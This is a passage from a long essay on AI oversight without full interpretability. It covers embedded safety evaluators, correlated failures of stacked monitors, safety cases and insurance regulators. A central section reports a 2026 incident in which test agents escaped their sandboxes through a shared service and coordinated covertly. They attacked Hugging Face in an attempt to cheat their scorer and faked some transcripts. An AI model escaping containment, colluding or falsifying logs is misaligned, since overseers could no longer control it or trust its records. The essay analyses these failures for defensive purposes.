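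On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without employee-level access, so the new reviews don't by themselves show what the new arrangement adds. Shorter visits have already produced findings. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had found several new vulnerabilities in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring after spending three weeks attacking it. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with an employee from Redwood Research, also found some.

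OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising "deep access", including model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and conversations with researchers. The details are narrower:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
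- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyses the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but concludes that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to, and none of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat from the pledge.

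In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't determine how much of the agreed access OpenAI has withheld, but its announcement offered Apollo only "selected" models and checkpoints, which is less than an employee would have.

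Apollo secured the right to describe these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from the two planned reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that weakens its conclusions. Readers should then be able to tell whether Apollo looked for a problem and found none or was unable to look.

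## Do the substitutes add up when they are combined?

Filters, groundedness checks, probes and monitors all miss some bad cases, so developers run several together and hope that each will catch what the others miss. How well this works depends on whether the checks miss different cases or the same ones.

### Three checks and a shared weakness

Suppose the insurer's developer screens the assistant's refusals with an output classifier, a groundedness check and a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Each misses 10 percent of the unfair refusals it should stop. If the failures are independent, so that a miss by one check makes a miss by the others no more likely, the share that gets past all three is

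0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Three mediocre checks would then do the work of one excellent check.

Now suppose that 5 percent of unfair refusals defeat all three checks at once. Each check still misses 10 percent overall, so out of every 100 unfair refusals it misses those 5 and another 5 from the remaining 95, which is about 5.3 percent of them. The share that gets past all three is

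0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

About 5 percent of cases then get through all three checks, fifty times as many as before, although each check's own test results are the same. Adding a fourth check would cut the share from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent if all four were independent, but would leave it at 5 percent if the new check had the same weakness as the others. Even if that weakness affected only 1 percent of cases, about 1.1 percent would get through.

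Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that any one check can block a reply. That isn't true of a cascade like Constitutional Classifiers++, whose second classifier examines only what the probe flags. If two independent checks each miss 10 percent of bad cases, 1 percent get through when either check can block, but 19 percent get through when both have to agree. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, however. If each check wrongly flags 1 percent of good replies, the system blocks about 2 percent of them when either check can block and 0.01 percent when both have to agree.

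Checks can share a weakness because they share training data. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably both make errors on cases those examples left out, and two models from the same family may misread the same unusual phrasing. Checks built in different ways can also depend on the same evidence. If the assistant refuses customers because they seem timid but writes only about clause 14, the classifier, the groundedness check and the monitor all work from text that omits the real reason. Comparing refusal rates for confident and timid customers would use different evidence and might reveal the problem.

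Some cases are also harder for every check. In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini, both the selected probe and a prompted language model did worst on attacks disguised as stories. If attacks were split equally among disguised stories, long prompts and conversations of several turns, the probe would miss about 24 percent and the language model about 13 percent. Even if their failures were independent within each kind of attack, 4.2 percent of attacks would get past both, compared with the 3.2 percent found by multiplying their overall miss rates, because the disguised attacks are harder for both.

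To measure shared failure, a developer has to run every check on the same bad cases and record which ones each check misses. In the example with the shared weakness, the second check would miss 53 percent of what got past the first, and the third would miss 95 percent of what got past both. With independent checks, both figures would be 10 percent. A hundred bad cases are usually enough to notice a difference that large. To show with 95 percent confidence that the checks together miss no more than 0.1 percent of bad cases, the developer needs about 3,000 cases, with none missed by every check. Either result covers only the kinds of bad case that somebody put in the test, so the developer can't find a blind spot that it shares with its checks.

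### Nanda's case for a portfolio

In May 2025 Neel Nanda argued that a combination of imperfect methods was the realistic aim. He was responding to a view he once held, that interpretability is the way to make safeguards reliable because a deceptive model's internal computation is much harder to fake than its outputs.

Nanda thought this held the two approaches to different standards. Tests of a model's behaviour can miss deception, but so can an examination of its activations, because concepts overlap and the tools for separating them make errors. An investigator who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether there was none or she missed it. Nobody knows whether she would need to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent to tell. Nanda expected neither approach to become highly reliable against systems far more capable than people. He roughly defined "highly reliable" as a 99.9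 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He was less sure of this forecast than of the weakness of current techniques, partly because AI systems might eventually do the research.

He therefore recommended using internal evidence alongside external methods. A developer could have another model read the chain of thought, edit it so that the original model concludes it isn't in a test, put the same question to many copies that can't coordinate their answers, or set traps. Internal evidence would be valuable partly because its errors might differ from those of the other methods.

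One reply was that a developer who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part, and so would not need to prove that the rest was harmless. The objection is good in principle, but others answered that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of models they try to explain. A reconstruction of the understood part might also carry over behaviour that nobody had understood.

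Another objection to the evidence for outside methods was that experiments in which models reveal their secrets mostly use models that nobody has trained very hard to make a good impression. Companies train commercial chatbots much harder to sound friendly, so a chatbot's activations may be better evidence than its words. Nanda answered that he had picked methods he thought could withstand this kind of training. The objection looks stronger now that OpenAI has reported a decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra.

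A researcher in AI control, which aims to keep models safe even if they are trying to cause harm, agreed with most of the argument but trusted chains of thought less than Nanda did. The most dangerous models may reason in a form people can't read. Control research therefore tends to rely on limiting what a model can do, for example by keeping it off the internet.

Nanda's argument is persuasive about what to aim for, but it leaves open how independent the methods are. If a developer uses the same examples of lying to train a deception probe and to design traps, both might miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

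### What went unnoticed before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how protections can fail together. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

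According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments intended to keep them away from the internet and the company's other systems, and security software looked for suspicious activity. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's products give a model and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions. OpenAI did monitor chains of thought, but mainly those of coding agents its own staff used.

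The sandboxes also shared one internal service that supplied the agents with software. Agents used it both to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, so the separation between agents and the separation from the internet, which looked like different protections, failed through the same service.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
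|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to test agents using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The service had crashed, and staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the faults it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July |
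| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to it arrived six days after it ended. By then, eight weeks had passed since a team first saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert worked, and the staff who answered it correctly identified its source. But they didn't think it serious enough to stop the test, and the managers in charge of incident response didn't realize how significant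 the message board was. If the same few people judge every alert, one misjudgment can defeat all the detectors at once.

OpenAI says its other safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions from its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task by more than 99 percent. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript the company tested. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through the monitoring it introduced after the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the replay triggered an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

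These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, and an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. An incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network setting, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring therefore worked in an incident that nobody had staged, though containment had failed again.

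The newer monitoring combines several of the partial measures. Probes read the activations, other models review the reasoning and actions, and AI investigators can read a whole transcript. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. Staff are expected to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If this is also a cascade, the system can't catch more than the probes do.

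### Working out a motive from transcripts

OpenAI and METR both studied the agents' transcripts afterwards but disagreed about the motive, meaning the goal that best explains what the agents did and predicts what they would do in other circumstances. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

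Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts containing raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, so stealing solutions would have gained them little. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by a forbidden route. The agents hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

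This is good evidence for METR's version, because the agents' reasoning, their messages and the order of events are all consistent with one another. OpenAI's figures help explain why the agents wanted to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. This pattern doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives.

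It is harder to say why so many agents helped one another. METR attributes it partly to a general inclination to help peers, and describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, suggests that the agents were only trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. Those risks seem to count against this simpler explanation, but some of the agents that took them believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose.

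OpenAI suspects that the models learned to cooperate in training, which had rewarded them for working together through an official tool. They may have extended the habit to unofficial tools. When OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that unauthorized information sharing between agents became more serious as training went on.

An experiment could help separate these explanations by giving an agent a solvable task and no reason to fear disqualification. The agent might still sacrifice its score if it wanted to help its peers, but it shouldn't if it cared only about its own task. METR couldn't run this experiment because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident. The investigators worked from text, so they also couldn't change the model's activations and see whether an agent still joined the attack. A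 probe that detected a concept such as "peer" wouldn't have settled the question without such a change.

The agents had also falsified some of the record. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, that showed one command when the agent had run another. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests, though it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. For reasons METR isn't sure of, the agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought. This makes their reasoning better evidence than that of a model that expects somebody to read it.

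The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. METR found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One of them summarised a deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making the deception clear. METR checked what it could by hand and didn't catch the model lying, but it says it might not have noticed. A model that analyses agents from its own family may share their weaknesses.

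METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to trace motives back to training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for setting terms too restrictive for an independent investigation. The criticism is fair with regard to causes, because the transcripts support a fairly confident account of what the agents were trying to achieve but a much weaker one of which change in training would have prevented it.

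### What a safety case would have to prove

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed them for advanced AI to make developers explain why they consider a system safe enough. A safety case has to connect the evidence to the conclusion, unlike a list of test results, so a critic can look for the weakest step.

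OpenAI wants the argument to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For one training run, the argument might be that the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm, that the sandbox will contain the model if it does, and that people will find out in time if the sandbox fails.

The claim about alignment would rest on the most indirect evidence. Impossible tasks and rewards for cheating both contributed to the July attack, and developers can fix both. But fixing known causes doesn't prove that training created no others, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a run. Developers can detect this recognition only from the model's words or activations, and either may fail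 to reveal it.

Containment is easier to check because testing a sandbox doesn't require understanding the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape or reach the internet. An escape reveals a fault that engineers can fix. Failure to escape is weaker evidence, because agents found several previously unknown software vulnerabilities before and during the July attack, and a model might hold back in the test. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxes alone and thinks models should be trained without live internet access.

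*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, reports that OpenAI asks for monitoring with high recall, meaning that it catches known types of misbehaviour, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. High recall on known types is little evidence that monitoring will catch new ones. The automatic pause also wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when staff responded to the alert and let the test continue.

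OpenAI also wants developers to store transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. This would protect evidence for an investigation, but it wouldn't have prevented the fakes METR found, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

Even if all three claims were well supported, the developer would still need evidence that alignment training, containment and monitoring don't fail together. A model more inclined to break out may also be better at finding holes in the sandbox and at leaving incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. The proposal includes a way to raise such problems. A second employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, the training team has to answer it, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.

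OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express, so they don't require a safety case for the insurer's use of a finished model. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers, but the insurer would still have to make its own argument that the assistant treats policyholders fairly.

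## What do regulators accept in place of an explanation?

The insurer's supervisor, the public authority that oversees insurance companies, may ask it to explain what its assistant does. Nobody can explain that fully, so financial authorities have begun to describe what a firm can offer instead. But several laws give the person affected a right to reasons, and a firm can't satisfy those laws with safeguards alone.

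### What insurance supervisors accept

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members from more than 200 jurisdictions, has made the clearest official statement on what to accept in place of an explanation. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) accepts that an insurer may be unable to make a highly complex system as explainable as desired. The insurer should then consider and document "complementary governance measures such as the use of guardrails or human oversight".

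That sentence doesn't define a guardrail or give an example. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it as "guardrails (eg enhanced data management) and human oversight", which adds an example and changes "or" to "and". Elsewhere, the IAIS uses the word for rules on when an insurer may deploy an AI system and for limits on how differently the insurer treats customers with similar risks, neither of which is a classifier that blocks a reply. The IAIS comes closest to describing such a classifier in a passage on systems bought from other companies, where it suggests mechanical controls on inputs and outputs, and "kill switches" that stop the system under conditions set in advance. The insurer's supervisor may therefore not have an output classifier in mind when it refers to guardrails.

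The IAIS also limits the concession by saying that supervisors should require insurers to explain their AI systems' outcomes meaningfully, especially in claims decisions. If the risks are high or explanation tools are limited, an insurer could use a simpler model instead. The IAIS paper creates no new requirements, so each national supervisor decides how far to follow it.

The IAIS points out that insurers that rent a model often have limited access to its code and training data, which makes human oversight less effective. It suggests contracts that require the vendor to be transparent about the model's architecture and training data sources, and that give the insurer a right to regular independent audits. An ordinary customer may struggle to get such terms. Anthropic, for example, withholds its models' architecture even from the METR staff who have employee-level access to its systems.

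### What the explanation tools can deliver

An insurer could try to avoid needing substitutes by using a technique that explains a model's output afterwards. One of the most widely used is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a prediction among its inputs.

Suppose a conventional pricing model charges £500 a year to insure a typical house. Old pipes alone raise the price to £600, and two earlier claims alone raise it to £550. A house with both costs £750. SHAP calculates how much each fact adds when it comes first and when it comes second, then takes the average:

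- Old pipes add £100 if they come first and £200 if they come second, an average of £150.
- The earlier claims add £50 if they come first and £150 if they come second, an average of £100.

The two averages add up to the £250 difference between this house and the typical one. The insurer can tell the customer that her pipes account for 60 percent of the increase and her earlier claims for 40 percent. In a similar example from the IAIS, a driver learns that driving history had a 40 percent impact on the premium.

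Even when the calculation is right, the customer may draw the wrong conclusion from it. She might expect to save £150 by replacing her pipes when she would save £200, because old pipes raise her premium more when she also has earlier claims. If she wants to know what to change, the insurer should rerun the model with new pipes.

Another technique, LIME, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simpler model to the results, much as ContextCite does by removing sentences. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list limitations of such tools besides the risk that an explanation is unfaithful. A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, explanations may not hold for a wider population, and there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They suggest that firms may need to combine several methods, since one may not be informative enough for a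 complex model.

These tools are also easier to use on a pricing model with a list of named inputs than on an assistant that reads a letter about a leaking pipe. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator, which found a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI outputs.

### Trading explanation for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that authorities openly recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. A firm would first have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones, including on substantially different inputs. An authority could then waive its explainability standards for a model that doesn't fully meet them but performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than traditional models.

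Bank supervisors expect closer checks on riskier models, and a model's complexity counts towards its risk rating. A model that nobody can explain may therefore face stricter demands for explanation than a simple one. The proposed waiver responds to this problem. It would let firms keep the benefits of a better model, but only if the model's explainability gap is limited. The authority would also have to consider how risky the model's use is.

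In return, the firm would need safeguards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest frequent tests of whether a model gives stable and repeatable results, some run by outsiders, and continuous monitoring of its outputs. They also mention better data governance, human oversight, and circuit breakers that automatically stop a model in extreme or unexpected situations. For uses that could seriously affect consumers, a firm might have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

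An insurer could test repeatability by submitting each of 500 claims 20 times in separate conversations. If the assistant approved a claim eight times and refused it twelve, the insurer would know that the outcome depended on chance. The test would not show whether the assistant was fair, because one that refused every timid customer all 20 times would still get a perfect score.

The waiver also depends on a measure of performance, which is harder to find for claims than for loans. A bank eventually learns how many borrowers defaulted, but an insurer has no later event that shows whether it was right to refuse to pay for the customer's floor. If it compares the assistant with past decisions by human handlers, it rewards the assistant for repeating their mistakes. If it counts successful appeals, an assistant that refuses only people who never appeal will look excellent. The requirement that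 performance be unambiguously better is therefore sensible, but an insurer would probably find it very hard to meet with a model that decides claims.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also mention the view of Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. Where they don't, there is no trade-off, and a waiver would bring no benefit.

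### Limiting the damage in bank capital rules

The proposals are strictest where a bank uses a model to calculate its regulatory capital, which it must hold to absorb losses. If the model underestimates risk, the bank can hold too little. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI models only for certain kinds of risk, or subjecting them to a stricter output floor.

An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below the standard method's figure. Under the international Basel III rules, the floor is 72.5 percent of that figure. As a simplified example, if the standard method requires £100 million of capital and the bank's model calculates £50 million, the floor raises the requirement to £72.5 million. If supervisors set a floor of 90 percent for AI models, the bank would need £90 million, regardless of the model's level of confidence in its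 estimate.

A floor works without an explanation because it limits the consequences of an error. The insurer could similarly let its assistant approve small payments and send larger ones to a person. Limiting the damage from wrongful refusals this way would be harder, since even a small claim can matter a great deal to the customer.

### Bank guidance changed in 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also issued draft advice in June 2026. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 optional practices and invited comments until 22 July. The FSB says the practices aren't meant to prescribe how firms should adopt AI. But supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations, according to *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*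 (2026), a summary by the law firm Linklaters.

The consultation also covered AI agents that act with little supervision. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) describes proposals to limit what agents can do and to require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount. The draft also suggested that firms might adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

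The FSB dropped this suggestion from its final report, published on 15 October. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This correction is useful because a manager supervising an employee can rely on a shared understanding of what an instruction means, which an agent may lack.

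The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the guidance that American bank supervisors had relied on since 2011. It expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It tells banks to use their own risk management to decide the right controls for anything it doesn't cover.

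The guidance still applies to other AI models, such as a neural network that scores loan applications. The Federal Reserve says that for some of these models, measuring interpretability or comparing them with other models may be more practical than assessing the underlying theory. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from managing models poorly.

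One of the other agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also rescinded an older handbook in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that handbook as an example of good practice because it covered whether a model's level of explainability suited its use. US bank guidance now neither accepts nor rejects guardrails as a substitute for explaining a language model.

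None of this directly governs an American insurer, because the states regulate insurance. The IAIS describes a model bulletin that state regulators adopted in December 2023, which says an insurer's controls should reflect the degree and nature of the risk to consumers.

### Laws that still require reasons

The IAIS suggests US credit rules as a useful parallel for insurers deciding what to tell customers. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses an application has to give the main reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score.

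In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex algorithms and said that a lender can't use the complexity of its technology as an excuse. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain if the bureau withdrew the circular. A bank that used a language model to refuse loans would be outside the new guidance on model risk, but it would still have to give the applicants its reasons.

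European data protection law covers a wider range of decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but the person affected can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Another article entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

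In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. The court decided that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

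This requires much less than full interpretability. A company can find out how different data would have changed a decision by running the model again, without understanding its internal workings. But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. A guardrail doesn't meet the requirement either, because it provides no reason for the decision.

The EU's AI Act requires both human oversight and explanation for systems it classes as high-risk, so a firm can't offer one in place of the other. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand a system's limitations, override its output and stop it. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main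 elements of the decision.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed duties include Articles 13 and 14. It is less clear whether Article 86, which is in a separate part of the Act, is also postponed.

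According to the IAIS, the Act's high-risk category for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't cover a claim for a damaged kitchen floor, so the customer with the leaking pipe would have to rely on data protection and insurance law instead.

### If the assistant only gives information

If the insurer uses its assistant only to find clauses and answer questions, and human handlers decide every claim, guardrails, retrieved context and limited interrogation can largely replace full interpretability, because the IAIS treats document retrieval as less risky than determining payments. Customers should know they are talking to an AI system and be able to reach a person.

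The IAIS also gives an example of what a chatbot might tell a customer: that it is 85 percent confident in its answer about her policy, and that a human can verify it. The figure is a claim about reliability that the insurer can check, though it doesn't explain why the chatbot gave that answer. Handlers could review 400 answers that carried this figure and see whether about 340 were right. A sample of that size would estimate the true rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. If only 240 were right, the figure would do harm by discouraging customers from asking for a human.

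The difference between informing and deciding can be small in practice. The customer asked whether her policy covered the floor, and the assistant said it didn't. If she believes that and never makes a claim, the outcome for her is the same as if the assistant had refused one. But the insurer has decided nothing, so it has no refusal to explain and no complaint to investigate.

The insurer already blocks promises of payment, and it could reduce this risk with a guardrail that also blocks statements that a claim will fail. The assistant would then show the customer clause 14, explain that a sudden burst might be treated differently, and tell her how to make a claim.

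### If the assistant decides claims

If the assistant decides claims by itself, the insurer needs reasons as well as safeguards. The IAIS says it is particularly important for insurers to explain the factors that determined the outcome in high-risk uses, and that insurers remain accountable for explaining decisions whatever tools they use. Customers should also be able to correct the data behind a decision and ask for a human to intervene.

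Suppose a refusal cites clause 14, but the insurer finds, by removing documents from the prompt, that the note about two earlier claims caused it. If the GDPR applies, telling the customer only about clause 14 would not describe the procedure actually applied to her data. Because she wouldn't know that the note mattered, she also couldn't correct it if one of those claims belonged to the previous owner of her house.

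The insurer might prefer not to mention the note if it treats earlier claims as a sign of fraud. The IAIS accepts that insurers may be unable to give customers details of how they detect fraud. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* allows less secrecy, at least for trade secrets, because an authority or court, rather than the company, weighs secrecy against disclosure.

Sending every refusal to a human handler wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If she sees only the assistant's reasoning and the clause it cites, she has little chance of noticing the note's effect. If she approves every refusal without examining it, the decisions would probably still count as automated under the law. She would need the full file, enough time and the authority to disagree.

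A better design would give the assistant a smaller part in the decision. It could extract the relevant facts from the customer's messages and the plumber's report, such as when the leak began and whether the pipe burst. The insurer would then use written rules to check those facts against the policy. The IAIS paper suggests something similar, decision trees for processing claims, because people can follow their logic. The insurer could tell the customer that it refused her claim because it had recorded the leak as lasting several months. The note about her earlier claims couldn't affect the rules unless someone wrote it into them.

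The extraction would still be opaque, and the assistant might record a sudden burst as a gradual leak without anyone knowing why. But the customer could see the recorded fact and dispute it, and her plumber could confirm that the pipe burst on 3 March.

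## When is trust without understanding justified?

Even if the insurer lets written rules decide its claims, it needs a model to read customers' letters and record when each leak began. Suppose staff check 1,000 of the recorded dates against the letters and find that 980 are correct. The insurer can then rely on the model because of this accuracy, without knowing how it finds the dates.

Suppose an engineer then discovers that the model takes the first date in the letter. This explains the 980 successes, because most customers give the date of the leak first. It also shows which letters will cause errors, such as those that open with the date the policy began. From the record alone, the insurer knows that the model gets about 2 percent of similar letters wrong. It doesn't know which ones, or that a new claim form asking for the policy date first would lead the model to pick the wrong date.

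### The comparison with medicines

Medicine is the usual example of justified trust without understanding. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) reports the views of Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford. He says that nobody fully knows how most of the 4,900 routinely prescribed drugs work, and that doctors use them because randomised trials have shown they help. He thinks "judicious testing" should be enough for AI models in medicine too.

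Shah also argues that an explanation can make people distrust an accurate model. One model predicted deaths in hospital partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. A doctor who learned this might stop trusting the model because priests don't cause deaths, even though its predictions were accurate. To decide whether to call the family, she only needs to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times it predicted death within 24 hours. She would need to know why the patient was likely to die if she were choosing a treatment.

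Boris Babic of the University of Toronto made the same comparison at a 2022 conference. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, he thinks patients trust drugs because of the regulatory processes behind them, and that explanations produced after a decision add little understanding. He compares such explanations to a court clerk's claim that a judge refused parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. That claim fits the data perfectly if every prisoner who was refused wore one, even if the shirt had nothing to do with the judge's decision.

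The comparison does show that a good trial can justify using something nobody understands. A trial also compares a treatment with the alternative, so the treatment only has to be better, not perfect. The insurer could run a similar trial by randomly assigning 1,000 claims to its assistant and 1,000 to human handlers, then having experienced reviewers judge the decisions without knowing who made them. If the reviewers found 30 wrongful refusals by the assistant and 60 by the handlers, the insurer would have a good reason to prefer the assistant.

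However, trial results are a better guide to how a drug will work later than to how a language model will. Next year's tablets will contain the same compound as those in the trial, but a developer can replace the model behind the insurer's assistant overnight. Human bodies also work in broadly similar ways, so doctors can expect a drug to help patients who weren't in the trial. The insurer has much less reason to expect a model that handles letters about pipes well to do the same with letters about subsidence. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

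Babic's point about regulation also makes the comparison with drugs less favourable to AI. A patient who takes a drug without understanding how it works relies on a regulator that required trials and can withdraw the drug, but the insurer's assistant has not been through a comparable process.

Shah makes an exception for AI that automatically denies people job interviews, bail, loans, health care programmes or housing. He thinks the law should require a causal explanation in those cases to ensure the decisions are fair. An assistant that refuses insurance claims is much closer to these cases than to a doctor's prediction, so his argument probably doesn't cover it.

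### Believing a process because it is reliable

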